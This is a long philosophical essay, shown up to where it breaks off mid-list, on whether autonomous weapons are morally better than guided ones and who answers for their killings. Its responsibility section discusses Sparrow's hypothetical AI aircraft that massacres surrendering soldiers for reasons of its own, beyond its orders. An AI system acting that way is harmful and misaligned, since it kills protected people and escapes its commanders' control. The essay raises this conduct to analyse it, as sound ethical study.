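A missile that recognised a school and turned away would be morally better than one that flew on and hit it. Some writers make the much broader claim that weapons that help select their targets are morally better in general. Sparrow (2007) mentions this view in passing in *Killer Robots*, where he writes that people normally expect smart bombs and other autonomous weapons to be more reliable, and that a number of critics even think it morally superior to use them instead of "dumb" weapons. His footnote cites Phillip Meilinger for the view and refers readers to Charles Dunlap for further discussion. Meilinger was a retired US Air Force colonel and Dunlap a serving Air Force lawyer, and both wrote about weapons that hit targets people had chosen.

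### The articles Sparrow cites

In *Precision Aerospace Power, Discrimination, and the Future of War* (2001), Meilinger argued that air power had made war more humane over the previous decade. He meant air power that used weapons guided by laser, camera, inertial sensors or satellite signals. Most of his evidence comes from NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo. In one attack, a U-2 spy plane filmed a suspected target, analysts in the United States decided that the film showed Serbian military vehicles, and an F-15E destroyed them with satellite-guided weapons, all within minutes. NATO dropped about 28,000 munitions in the campaign. Human Rights Watch counted 90 incidents in which they killed or injured civilians, or roughly one for every 310 munitions.

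That is a good record of accuracy, but two of the gravest incidents he describes came from choosing the wrong target. Somebody gave aircrews the wrong target in Belgrade, and they accurately hit the Chinese embassy. Near Djakovica, pilots attacked a column that intelligence sources had called military, and killed as many as 73 civilians. Meilinger later wrote in *Sanctuary from Above* (2015) that guided munitions are "only as good as the intelligence used to guide them".

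Two weapons in the 2001 article select their own targets. One is the sensor-fused weapon, a cluster bomb whose forty bomblets each home in on the heat of a vehicle. The crew chooses the area, and the bomblets select among the vehicles in it. Meilinger mentions this weapon while discussing the trouble that cluster bombs were causing the Air Force, and he does not claim that its ability to select targets makes it morally better. The other is the land mine, which he condemns because it cannot tell friend from foe.

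His main moral comparison is between air attack and older ways of fighting, such as sieges, blockades and sanctions. He contrasts Iraq's figure of 2,300 civilians killed by the 1991 air campaign with a UNICEF estimate of half a million extra child deaths in the years of sanctions that followed. Later surveys discredited that estimate. Even if it had been right, it would have been a reason to prefer bombing to blockade, whether people or weapons chose the targets.

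Dunlap (1999), in *Technology*, does not share the hope that guided munitions will humanise war. He opens with John Donne, who wrote in 1621 that artillery had shortened wars and spared blood. He then describes how an enemy may respond when accurate weapons defeat the usual defences. In Bosnia the Serbs chained captured UN troops to potential targets. In Kuwait the Iraqis set oil fields alight, and the smoke interfered with guided weapons. An accurate strike on a power grid can also cut off services that civilians need to live. He concludes that guided munitions are "no panacea" and in some cases could put civilians at greater risk, but he does not discuss weapons that choose their own targets.

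Sparrow's footnote therefore supports a claim about accuracy, although the passage is about choosing targets. He draws the distinction himself a few sentences later, when he says that autonomous weapons are more than guided weapons, "which attack targets that have been chosen for them". The mix-up matters for his argument because he uses the good reputation of smart bombs, which they earned without choosing their targets, to show that a weapon's autonomy can't be mere unpredictability.

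### Credit earned by guided weapons

Other authors have since made the moral claim about autonomous weapons directly. One is David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who helped plan the 1991 air campaign against Iraq. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, he expects such weapons to make the use of force more ethical if they are responsibly designed, suitably controlled and used by experienced operators. He may be right, but the Kosovo record is not evidence for this, because people chose the targets there.

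Even guided weapons have earned less credit than the cockpit videos suggested. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American commanders had to estimate how many civilians an air strike would kill and get the defence secretary's approval if they expected more than 30 deaths. *The New York Times* reported that July that commanders had proposed more than 50 strikes above that threshold and that Donald Rumsfeld had approved them all.

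Azmat Khan's 2021 investigation for the same newspaper drew on more than 1,300 of the Pentagon's own assessments of reported civilian casualties. None of the records she obtained included a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action. The doctrine of precision seems to have come to reward careful procedure more than fewer deaths. An autonomous weapon could fit easily into such a system, because a tested error rate and a signed approval are the kind of thing a procedure can record.

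Accuracy may also change how often governments fight. *Sky High*, an essay published in The National Interest around 2001, argued that precision strikes had made it much easier to win domestic support for using force, because people expected the results to be clean, decisive and safe for their own side. If so, a more accurate weapon can kill fewer civilians per strike but more in total, because governments use force more often. That worry applies to autonomous weapons too, but it doesn't depend on whether a person or the weapon selects the target.

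### Fear, anger and revenge

The roboticist Ronald Arkin's paper "The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems" (2010) does address target selection, and compares robots with soldiers as they actually behave. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) summarises the advantages Arkin expects. A robot can be exposed to more danger while it confirms a target, because nobody dies if it is destroyed. It will have better sensors than a soldier and will combine information from many sources faster. It will also be free of fear, anger and the usual human biases.

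Arkin cites a 2006 US Army mental-health survey of troops in Iraq. About one in ten said they had mistreated civilians or damaged their property needlessly, and fewer than half agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. Arkin concludes that a robot only has to be better than soldiers like these, not perfect.

Sparrow rejects that standard. If a soldier negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters, it is no defence that other soldiers typically kill three. Soldiers owe it to civilians never to kill them deliberately or negligently, and we can demand this even though few armies live up to it. On his view, sending a machine that is bound to fail to meet this demand could be right only if the number of dead civilians were all that mattered.

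The example is convincing for a soldier who could have held fire, but less so for a commander who must send either a platoon or a weapon and knows that the platoon will make mistakes too. Suppose the platoon would kill three civilians and the weapon two, with the same military result. A commander who still sends the platoon accepts an extra civilian death and should be able to give the victim's family a reason for it.

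Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, and Neil Renic, who works on the ethics of killing in war, doubt that a lack of passion makes killing more humane. Their paper *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) points out that colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide involved systematic violence. Those campaigns also involved hatred, so they are imperfect evidence about killing without emotion, but they show that the people who give orders can be full of hatred while others carry the orders out methodically. A weapon with no desire for revenge will still carry out a vengeful commander's order, and it lacks the revulsion that sometimes stops a soldier.

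A practical problem with Arkin's argument is that freedom from fear and anger would help most where autonomous weapons are likely to perform worst. Fear and anger do the most harm when soldiers patrol a town among people they can't tell apart from the enemy. Sparrow thinks the ethical use of autonomous weapons in such places is unlikely for the foreseeable future, because telling a fighter from a civilian there depends on context and on guesses about intention. He accepts that they may be more reliable than people against submarines, aircraft or tanks in a confined area. But a crew hunting a submarine has few civilians nearby to harm out of anger.

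### The smart sea mine

In the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*, written after a Pentagon speech in August 2023, retired Marine colonel T. X. Hammes points out that the United States has had autonomous weapons since at least 1979. That year it fielded the Captor, a mine that held a torpedo on the seabed and released it when sensors confirmed a designated target in range. The US Navy now also has the Quickstrike, a mine that selects its targets with its own sensors. Hammes thinks it fair to assume that a mine designed to discriminate between targets is less likely to hurt non-combatants than an ordinary one.

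It is hard to dispute that a smart mine is morally better than a simple one in the same water. Nobody is there to choose when a ship arrives, so the choice is between a weapon that selects badly and one that selects better. This does not show that the smart mine is better than a guided torpedo whose crew has identified a ship, because the comparison was only with a mine that cannot tell ships apart.

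The owner of a more selective weapon may also use it in riskier places, which can cancel out the gain in safety. Suppose a smart mine ignores nine out of ten merchant ships that would have set off an ordinary mine. If a navy lays smart mines in a busy strait where it would never have laid ordinary ones, and the strait carries ten times as much merchant traffic as the waters it would otherwise have mined, the smart mines will hit as many merchant ships as ordinary mines would have hit in the quieter waters.

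### Sparing one's own soldiers

Governments have a duty to their own troops as well as to the other side's civilians. In 2010, the philosopher Bradley Strawser argued for the principle that a state should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary lethal risk, so it ought to use a remotely piloted drone if the drone can do a just task as well as a crewed aircraft. He did not extend this to autonomous weapons, because he thought the objections to them were strong enough to override the principle.

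Erich Riesen does extend it in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), published on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association. A drone pilot in Nevada is already safe from enemy fire, so Riesen adds two other risks from which a state should protect its soldiers: psychological harm, such as post-traumatic stress, and moral risk, meaning the burden of being to blame for a wrongful death. Weapons that selected their own targets would leave fewer young people deciding who dies. His argument holds only if the weapons follow the laws of war as closely as the average human-operated drone does. He argues against a ban on developing them and does not claim that armies should use them now.

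In Riesen's argument about blame, either a lone commander or a panel of eleven people must decide on a drone strike that would kill three civilians, and both would make the same mistake. Riesen prefers the panel because he thinks blame is like pain, in that doubling the amount one person bears makes it more than twice as bad. For example, suppose that carrying *c* units of blame is as bad as *c*². A commander who carries 11 units has a burden of 121, while eleven people who carry one unit each have a combined burden of 11. Riesen argues that an autonomous weapon would similarly spread the blame for a mistake among designers, testers, regulators and commanders.

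But people may take less care when each of them has less to answer for. Riesen sees this danger with drone pilots but says diffused responsibility cannot affect how a machine behaves. It can, however, affect the engineers who set the machine's threshold for attacking and the officials who approve it, and they largely determine how the machine behaves. If sharing the blame led the panel to approve twice as many bad strikes, more civilians would die, even though its members might still feel better than the lone commander.

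Hammes gives a more military version of the argument. Russia and Ukraine jam each other's radio links, and both fly far more drones than anyone could supervise closely for long. He thinks refusing autonomy was reasonable when analysts had days to study each target, but that sending citizens into a large war without weapons that work would be deeply unethical. His argument depends heavily on the war being worth winning, because the same weapons would protect an aggressor's soldiers equally well.

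### Human judgment in war

Heller (2023) argues that in obeying the laws of war, "humans are the problem, not the solution". He thinks critics of autonomous weapons assume that soldiers see the world accurately and understand it rationally. Soldiers, he says, suffer from confirmation bias, overconfidence, stereotyping and half a dozen other well-studied faults, and training does little to correct them. In his view, some of the law's central requirements, such as identifying combatants and recognising surrender, involve "little more than object ...".

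The record of human error supports part of this. According to Larry Lewis, an analyst who studied civilian harm for the US military, American forces had misidentified their targets in about half of the cases in which they harmed civilians in Afghanistan. The crews and commanders at Djakovica and Minab made the same kind of mistake.

Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that no critic they know of thinks soldiers are mostly good. Lawyers wrote the laws of war for flawed people, who can at least understand what it means to kill someone. Describing soldiers as faulty information processors, and then finding that machines process information better, decides the moral question in advance.

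They also accuse Heller of comparing real people with imaginary machines. Their example of a real machine is Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding targets with AI. Its users could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds, and a person working that fast is hardly judging each target.

Maven is awkward evidence for either side because a person still approved each target. It shows what happens when software hurries human judgment, not when a weapon chooses targets without it. Heller could even say that it proves his point about people. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early use of AI in American targeting in Somalia had reduced civilian harm, and reported that harm increased. The United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year the Pentagon set up Maven,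 so it is difficult to say how much of any increase was due to software. But the finding is a good reason not to take the promised improvement for granted.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) gives a soldier's testimony. In August 2009, Ramos and his platoon of US Army Rangers were twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

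Ramos concludes that people should keep the decision to kill in close combat on the ground, although he thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. He also says that software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have helped him. His story shows how people fail more than why they should keep the decision. He doesn't blame fear or revenge for the mistake. His sources all agreed and were all wrong, and a machine given the same reports could well have fired too. His conclusion is better supported by what he did afterwards, when he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. No weapon could have done that, which is a reason to want a person in charge even where the person would not shoot any better.

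### Killing without a decision at that moment

Duncan MacIntosh, a philosopher at Dalhousie University, disputes that killing is always better under direct human control. In "Fire and Forget" (2021), he argues that using a weapon that acts on its own would be morally required in surprisingly many situations.

Weapons that choose their own targets might be morally better where a further decision at the moment of killing would let somebody do worse. For example, a commander at headquarters may calmly settle on a fair rule for choosing targets and have good reason to expect that tired or prejudiced people will depart from it later. Or a threat to retaliate may deter an attack only if the enemy believes that nobody will lose their nerve.

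One objection is that new information may arrive after the decision. By the time the weapon strikes, the enemy may have surrendered, or a bus may have stopped beside the target. A rule written in advance can allow only for the events its writers foresaw. A retaliation that nobody can call off is a stronger deterrent, but it is also more frightening, because it will go ahead even if the warning was false. The argument therefore works best for short intervals and quiet places, where little is likely to change between the decision and the death.

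MacIntosh also uses "fire and forget" more broadly than usual. He includes both weapons that decide whom to kill and weapons that later kill a target a person has already selected. A cruise missile flying to a fixed bunker is a guided weapon that fits the second description, so avoiding a last-moment decision does not require a weapon that selects its own targets.

### Respect for the enemy

The arguments so far concern whom the weapon kills or what happens to the people who use it. In a 2016 article, Sparrow asks whether it would be wrong for an autonomous weapon to kill even a legitimate target. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's argument in "War and Massacre" (1972) that anything we intentionally do to another person, even in war, must be aimed at him "as a subject". On this view, soldiers who distinguish combatants from civilians recognise the other person as someone who might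 have a right not to be attacked, and have to find something about him that makes the attack permissible. When an autonomous weapon attacks, no one seems to decide whether this particular person should live or die, so no one has shown him that recognition.

Sparrow then weakens his own argument, which treats the robot as the killer, by granting that most such weapons are probably better understood as tools. In that case, the relationship that matters is between the officer who launches the weapon and the people it kills. The officer doesn't know who they are, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates a thousand kilometres away. Someone who lays a mine cannot know who will step on it, because that hasn't been determined yet. If respect is possible in those cases, it is hard to see why it should be impossible with weapons that choose their own targets.

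The remaining argument appeals to convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no suffering, but almost everyone thinks it is a grave wrong because it expresses contempt. Whether an act expresses contempt depends partly on what people in a society take it to mean. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong hostility to letting robots kill people, and interprets this hostility as a widespread belief that doing so treats human beings like vermin. He thinks this is enough to justify a treaty against the weapons, but admits that the case is weaker than many critics would like.

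In their reply, *Robots and Respect* (2016), Jenkins and Purves argue that the distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. In their view, if long-range bombardment involves no failure of respect, neither does launching an autonomous weapon. They add that if sending soldiers would be permissible and an autonomous weapon would cause fewer civilian casualties, sending the weapon is consistent with an ordinary understanding of respect.

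The comparison weakens Sparrow's claim that no one decides, a problem he had largely recognised himself. It is less effective against the argument from convention, since two acts with the same effects can express different things. The point about casualties doesn't fully answer him either, because he is asking what we owe the enemy soldier whom the weapon kills, and that soldier is no better off because fewer civilians died. Still, a convention is a weak basis for a permanent ban, because conventions can change. In survey experiments that Michael Horowitz published in 2016, Americans became more willing to support autonomous weapons when he told them that the weapons could protect American troops or that other countries were developing them. If opinion moved far enough, Sparrow's argument would lose its main premise, though it would be odd if public acceptance alone made killing people by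 robot respectful.

### Which arguments require a weapon that chooses?

One way to test each argument that autonomous weapons are morally better is to replace the autonomous weapon with an accurate guided one and see whether the moral advantage remains.

| Claimed advantage | Must the weapon choose its target? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer civilians die near the target | No | Accuracy is enough if a person has chosen the right aim point |
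| The attacker feels no fear | Usually not | A remote operator is already out of danger |
| The attacker feels no anger or prejudice | Yes | These can affect any person who selects targets |
| A smart mine spares ships that a blind one would sink | Yes | Nobody is present to choose when a ship arrives |
| One's own soldiers are safer | Not while radio links work | A remote operator can choose from a distance |
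| Fewer soldiers carry guilt or trauma | Yes | The aim is to relieve people of the choice |
| Human errors of recognition are avoided | Partly | Software that warns a person might catch some of them |
| Nobody can change the decision at the last moment | No | A person can choose the target before launch |

Riesen argues that militaries ought to use non-lethal means when these don't put their own soldiers at unnecessary risk, and that machines can take risks that soldiers can't. But he also concedes that this argument for restraint applies equally to remotely piloted weapons.

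The advantages that need only accuracy have a long combat record, though people can waste them by choosing targets badly, as they did at the embassy in Belgrade. Most advantages that need the weapon to choose its own targets depend on it recognising them at least as well as the people it replaces. The smart mine is an exception, because it only has to do better than a mine that recognises nothing. The condition also applies to Riesen's hope of sparing soldiers guilt and trauma, since he would give up that benefit if the weapon killed more civilians than a drone with an operator.

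## Do a commander's orders determine what an autonomous weapon does?

Even a weapon that chose targets better than soldiers do would sometimes kill the wrong people, and somebody would have to answer for it. Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or misread its orders. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or that killing them would frighten other troops. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow argues that when there is no pilot, nobody could fairly face that charge.

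His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A war is just only if people can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
2. If a weapon's autonomy were only unpredictability, using the weapon would be like firing long-range artillery. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that a shell will land off target, and answers for it if one does.
3. But then the more autonomous a weapon was, the less confidence anyone could have that it would attack the intended targets.
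4. People expect smart weapons to be more reliable than "dumb" ones, so autonomy must be something other than unpredictability.
5. What sets autonomous weapons apart is that they choose their own targets. Their orders influence what they do but do not determine it.
6. It is unfair to hold officers responsible for decisions they did not control. As weapons become more autonomous, officers control less of what they do, until at some point it is unfair to hold the commander responsible at all.
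7. The programmers cannot control or predict a weapon that learns from experience either, and it makes no sense to punish a machine that cannot suffer.
8. Nobody can then fairly answer for the deaths, so it is wrong to use the weapon.

Even apart from its reliance on the record of guided bombs, the contrast with artillery is weaker than it looks, because a weapon can be unpredictable in one respect and reliable in another. Suppose a munition searches an area with five tanks in it, attacks a tank 95 times out of 100, and is equally likely to attack any of the five. Its commander can be 95 per cent sure that it will attack a tank but only 19 per cent sure that it will attack a particular one. Autonomy might therefore be a kind of unpredictability after all, but about which individual target the weapon attacks rather than the type of target.

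Sparrow says little about what autonomy is if it is not unpredictability. He writes that the weapon "could" attack the wrong target, that the meaning of this "could" must remain somewhat mysterious, and that free will is too large a topic for his article. The word "determine" is also a problem, because an order alone never determines what a weapon does. Where a shell lands also depends on the wind and the wear in the barrel. A munition with fixed software selects its target based on its program and the camera image as well as the order. Sparrow must mean something stronger than that. He does describe future weapons whose actions respond to their own "desires", "beliefs" and "values", and which revise their beliefs as they go.

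He did not think that the weapons of his day were like that. He says that most of the weapons then called autonomous were fire-and-forget systems that could steer themselves or pursue a target to a limited extent, and that they raised no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. It is less clear what he would say about LOCAAS, the small cruise missile designed to search for tanks. He mentions it as a weapon that would make its own decisions about targets, but it had no values and nothing like a desire. His argument covers LOCAAS if autonomy means selecting targets, but not if it means acting on one's own beliefs and values.

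### Child soldiers

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers to show that something can make its own choices without being responsible for them. A child with a rifle can make plans and decide whom to shoot, but does not understand the morality of killing well enough to deserve punishment for it. The child's commander gives orders but does not control what the child does. Sparrow adds that sending a child assassin might be a more reliable way to kill a particular enemy than dropping a bomb from a great height. The child will probably kill the right person, but might not, and Sparrow thinks this possibility comes with the ability to choose.

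Sparrow therefore imagines a category between tools and full moral agents. Tools, such as shells, have little or no autonomy, and whoever uses them is responsible for what they do. Full moral agents are responsible for their own actions. Things in the middle category have internal states that work like goals, so their actions no longer belong to the people who activated them, but they lack the moral understanding to be responsible themselves. Sparrow expects weapons to become autonomous enough to enter this category and to stay in it for the foreseeable future. He notes that a weapon that became a full moral agent would defeat its purpose, because it would be a person, and losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier.

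In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, the philosophers Simpson and Müller (2015) accept that sometimes nobody is fully responsible for a killing. Their example is the 1993 murder of the toddler James Bulger by two ten-year-olds. If the boys' parents could not have foreseen it, they argue, nobody was fully responsible. But they deny that the same is true of killings by child soldiers. In their view, Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children carried out. Simpson and Müller compare this with giving a learner the keys to a car and failing to supervise the drive. The person who handed over the keys is not excused because the learner is nearly competent.

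This is convincing about Kony, partly because arming children is wrong from the start. But a commander who sent a thoroughly tested weapon might be neither malicious nor negligent. Simpson and Müller compare such cases to building a bridge. An engineer designs a bridge to withstand a reasonable range of conditions, and if a once-in-300-years flood sweeps it away, the deaths may be nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller think a weapon could likewise kill wrongly on rare occasions without anyone being to blame, and that using it could still be permissible if it distributed the risks fairly.

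Sparrow can accept part of this, since he says that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody is responsible for a death. He objects to weapons for which nobody is typically responsible for the deaths they cause. The dispute is then partly about how often an autonomous weapon would kill wrongly without anyone having been careless, and neither side can work that out from the idea of autonomy alone.

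### Three ways to break the link

People who say that autonomy breaks the link between an order and an action may mean that the order no longer causes the action, that it no longer determines which action occurs, or that nobody can attribute the action to the commander. The table shows that one of these can be true when another is false.

| Case | Does the order cause the act? | Does it settle which act occurs? | Is the act attributable to the person in authority? |
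|---|---|---|---|
| A laser-guided bomb hits the bridge the crew aimed at | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A shell lands off target and kills a farmer | Yes | No | Yes |
| A soldier on patrol murders a prisoner | Only by putting the soldier there | No | Usually not, unless the officer had reason to expect it |
| A minister agrees in advance to answer for a weapon that others launch | The minister gives no order | No | Perhaps |
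| An autonomous weapon attacks one of five tanks | Yes | No | Disputed |

The minister's case is adapted from Champagne and Tonkens's *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the weapon does. This would give the victims' families someone to hold to account. However, accepting blame for something does not make it one's fault.

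Sparrow calls it obvious that orders influence the weapon, which would have attacked nobody if it had stayed in its hangar. When he writes that autonomy breaks a connection, he means the one between the programmers and the results. His argument establishes that the order no longer determines which target the weapon attacks, but this is a modest result because it follows from saying that the weapon selects its targets. His conclusion is about attributing responsibility, and the stray shell shows that an officer can be responsible for a death that no order determined.

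Sparrow suggests two other conditions that might matter when he writes in a note that people blame whoever uses a weapon of mass destruction for all the deaths it causes, because the user should have expected civilian deaths and because nobody else could plausibly be blamed. He thinks both reasons may fail to apply to an autonomous weapon, though they usually apply to a munition with fixed recognition software. Its commander can ask how often it makes mistakes, nobody would blame the munition, and the programmers are to blame only if they were careless or hid its faults.

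Choosing to start something makes a person responsible for starting it, but extending that responsibility to what happens next takes a further argument, perhaps about control over risk. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) therefore answers Sparrow too quickly when it says that the commander had control because the commander chose whether to activate the weapon. The officer in the table also chose whether to send out the patrol, but the soldier was still responsible for the murder.

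### An order to attack for 30 minutes

An order can leave a lot undecided. For example, at 10:00 a commander might order a drone with several small missiles to attack armoured vehicles in a certain valley for the next 30 minutes.

The drone's software identifies "armoured vehicles" using a category that its makers built from thousands of labelled pictures, perhaps years before the order. The makers decided then whether to include armoured ambulances, or bulldozers with steel plates round the cab. In his 2016 article, Sparrow mentions decommissioned tanks that stand in playgrounds for children to climb on, which fit almost any description of an armoured vehicle. The order does not settle whether the category includes such vehicles, and the commander may not know what the makers decided.

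At 10:06 the camera picks up a vehicle under a camouflage net. The software gives it a score of 0.87, and the drone attacks anything that scores above 0.85. The score depends on a very large number of internal values, which were adjusted during training until the program's answers mostly agreed with the labels in its training data. Nobody wrote a rule for scoring this vehicle, and a little more shade on the net might have lowered its score to 0.84. The order doesn't specify how sure the drone must be, so an engineer or officer set the threshold, but neither that person nor the commander could have predicted that this vehicle would exceed it. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, treats this as a central problem with machine learning in weapons. In his view, the people behind the weapon remain fully responsible for decisions that they can neither directly control nor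 reasonably expect to predict.

At 10:14 the crew of one vehicle climbs out with raised hands, and a bus full of passengers stops beside another. The order's wording still covers both vehicles, although the commander would probably want the drone to spare at least the first. Soldiers could hold their fire or radio for instructions. In *From Smart to Autonomous Weapons*, the political scientists Steele and Heinze doubt that a munition circling over enemy territory could recognise human shields around a radar, or calculate how many civilian deaths destroying the radar would justify. A more careful order might exclude vehicles whose crews are surrendering, but that would help only if the drone could detect a surrender.

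At 10:18 jamming cuts the radio link. Until then the commander could have recalled the drone, so letting it continue was also a decision. For the next 12 minutes, the drone can still attack under the order given at 10:00. A setting that somebody chose before launch, not the order, determines whether it does so, circles until the link returns, or flies home. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists lost communications among the special risks of autonomous military systems, along with action too fast for a commander to intervene. Sparrow expected enemies to attack the links early in a war.

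*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) warns that a delay between authorising an attack and carrying it out lets a commander claim not to know exactly what the system did. The commander in the example could truthfully claim not to know what the drone attacked at 10:25, but should have known that it might still be attacking then and could have ordered it to return if it lost contact.

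The order helps cause each of these attacks, but it does not determine which vehicles the drone attacks, because that also depends on the labels, the threshold, the link setting and what is in the valley. This can be true even if the drone has no goals of its own.

Steele and Heinze conclude that with increasingly autonomous weapons the location of intent "becomes both diffused and confused". "Diffused" is a fair description of the intent behind the drone's attack. The commander intended the drone to destroy armoured vehicles, its makers intended it to recognise a certain category, and perhaps nobody intended it to attack the vehicle beside the bus. Steele and Heinze fear that every civilian death would then count as unintended and so be excused. But by their own account, the just war tradition excuses unintended deaths only if the attacker took reasonable precautions, so it would not excuse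 a commander who never asked what the drone does when it loses contact.

They use "confused" to mean that such a weapon seems to choose its targets but has no true intentions, because any intentions it has come from human programming.

### Robillard's dilemma

The philosopher Michael Robillard argues in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) that a weapon of this kind is impossible, because it is incoherent to describe a machine as making genuine decisions for which it is not morally responsible. If the weapon is a genuine agent, it is responsible for its own decisions, and it also has rights or interests, so reprogramming it or making it fight could be a serious wrong. If it is not an agent, its decisions belong to the people who designed, programmed and used it. Robillard compares such a weapon to an institution, and sees no moral difference between an office full of clerks and a piece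 of software that follows the same procedure.

*What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) similarly describes these weapons as executing targeting decisions that their human programmers made. That fits the armoured ambulance in the example, since somebody decided whether to include it. It fits the vehicle under the net less well, because nobody had made a decision about vehicles that looked like that. Robillard's account of responsibility does not require such a decision. In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, he holds people responsible for harm if they knew or should have known they were contributing to it and could have acted otherwise. He regards harm that no rational person could have foreseen as an accident, like any other unforeseeable equipment failure. He thinks talk of a responsibility gap is dangerous because it encourages designers and officers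 to stop asking whether they were at fault.

A commenter on that post replied that there might still be a practical gap, since it can be very hard to work out which of the many people involved to blame. Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, admits that assigning responsibility would be complicated and imprecise, and suggests borrowing ideas from the law on compensation, such as strict liability. Under strict liability, a drug company can owe damages for a harmful product even if it was not careless. This might get the victims paid, but it does not answer Sparrow's question of whom it would be fair to blame.

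Sparrow can answer the charge of incoherence by returning to the example of the child. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes real decisions but bears little or no blame for them, because someone can be able to choose a target without understanding why it would be wrong to shoot it. Robillard allows for degrees of autonomy, but he says that responsibility would fall on the weapon "in direct proportion" to its autonomy, and he leaves no share unassigned. Sparrow claims that the commander's share can shrink before the machine is able to take on any of it, which is a coherent position, though it may be false.

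However, the comparison with a child answers Robillard better than it answers Sparrow's other critics. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, use the same comparison against Sparrow. When a young child does harm, nobody thinks that some blame is missing because the child can't bear it. They suggest looking for people who are indirectly to blame, such as careless engineers, and asking whether the machine has enough control over its behaviour to keep its risks acceptable. They call a lack of such control a control gap.

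Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, like Robillard, consider responsibility gaps incoherent, but for a different reason. They define a gap as a case where blame is fitting but there is no human to blame. If blame is fitting, they argue, there is a reason to assign it, and nobody can have a reason to do something impossible. This argument is stronger against gaps as they define them than against Sparrow's position. Sparrow does not have to claim that blame is fitting when the aircraft bombs the prisoners. His premise is that a just war requires someone who could fairly be held responsible, and a war can fail to meet that requirement.

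### Real choice or target selection?

Sparrow writes that if machines are "really choosing their own targets", nobody can hold the commanding officer responsible for the deaths. His conclusion depends on what "really choosing" means.

If it means only target selection, the argument would also apply to the radar-hunting Harpy and even to a land mine. Sparrow does say of anti-personnel mines that no one takes responsibility for the decision about who gets killed. But he is criticizing the people who lay them for not taking responsibility, so it would be strange to treat his remark as an excuse for them.

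Suppose instead that really choosing means acting for one's own reasons. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, an article from the technology think tank IEET, quotes a similar definition of "strong autonomy", in which the robot can act for reasons internal to it and in the light of its own experience. Such a weapon might decide to kill prisoners for a reason nobody gave it, and it would then be much harder to call the killing the commander's act.

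Even so, the commander might share the blame. Sparrow's rule that nobody else is responsible for what an autonomous agent does is too strict, and in a note he calls it an oversimplification himself. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, points out that under this rule no soldier has ever acted autonomously in war, because soldiers do not fight purely for their own ends.

The aircraft in Sparrow's example may not have reasons of its own. Sparrow explains in another note that its "reasons" are how an observer might interpret the result of a complex calculation, in which the aircraft weighs objectives that people programmed into it, such as preserving friendly forces or attacking enemy morale. If programmers told the aircraft to value frightening the enemy and gave it no rule against killing prisoners, the massacre followed from their instructions. They, and any officer who knew about those instructions,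 would bear heavy responsibility for it.

No public account of the Harpy, the Russian V2U or the drones near Bakhmut gives good reason to think that they have goals of their own. They select targets by matching sensor data to what people told them to attack, or they attack whatever they find in a set place. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) describes AI as the latest stage in a long trend, from artillery through strategic bombing to precision weapons, that has distanced attackers from their victims without changing the underlying morality. This view is more accurate about these weapons than the comparison with children, but it is a little too reassuring, because a distant gunner still chooses where to aim, while the drone's commander chose only a valley and a type of vehicle.

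Sparrow has since partly accepted this view. His 2016 article defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets without human oversight and is so complex that, even when it works perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what it will attack and why. That definition does not require real choice, and Sparrow suspects that his argument about responsibility depends on a more demanding idea of autonomy. He adds that at least some of the weapons under development seem likely to have no agency at all, and arguably just transmit the intentions of the people who command their use.

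That concession seems right, and it means that target selection alone does not support the conclusion of 2007. It is fair to ask a commander to explain sending a drone with that software to that valley for half an hour. It would still be unfair to blame a commander who could not have known that the software misidentified a common kind of tractor as a tank. But the excuse is then the commander's ignorance, not the drone's freedom to choose, and the next people to question are those who tested the drone, about what they told its users.

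## What does a commander still control after launch?

Once an autonomous weapon has lost contact, its commander cannot steer it, recall it or see what it attacks. Any remaining control comes from the order and the choice to give it. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that this is enough control for the commander to be responsible. He is answering Sparrow's claim that it is unfair to hold officers responsible for decisions they did not control, and he accepts for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control.

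He mostly uses "responsibility" to mean answerability. Other people may fairly ask an answerable officer to explain and justify a decision, and perhaps to apologise to those it harmed, whether or not the officer deserves blame.

### An order for a compound and an order for a region

Himmelreich calls his version of control robust tracking control. A commander has it over an outcome if three conditions hold:

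1. There is some order that the commander is able to give.
2. If the commander gave that order, the outcome would follow in every relevantly similar situation.
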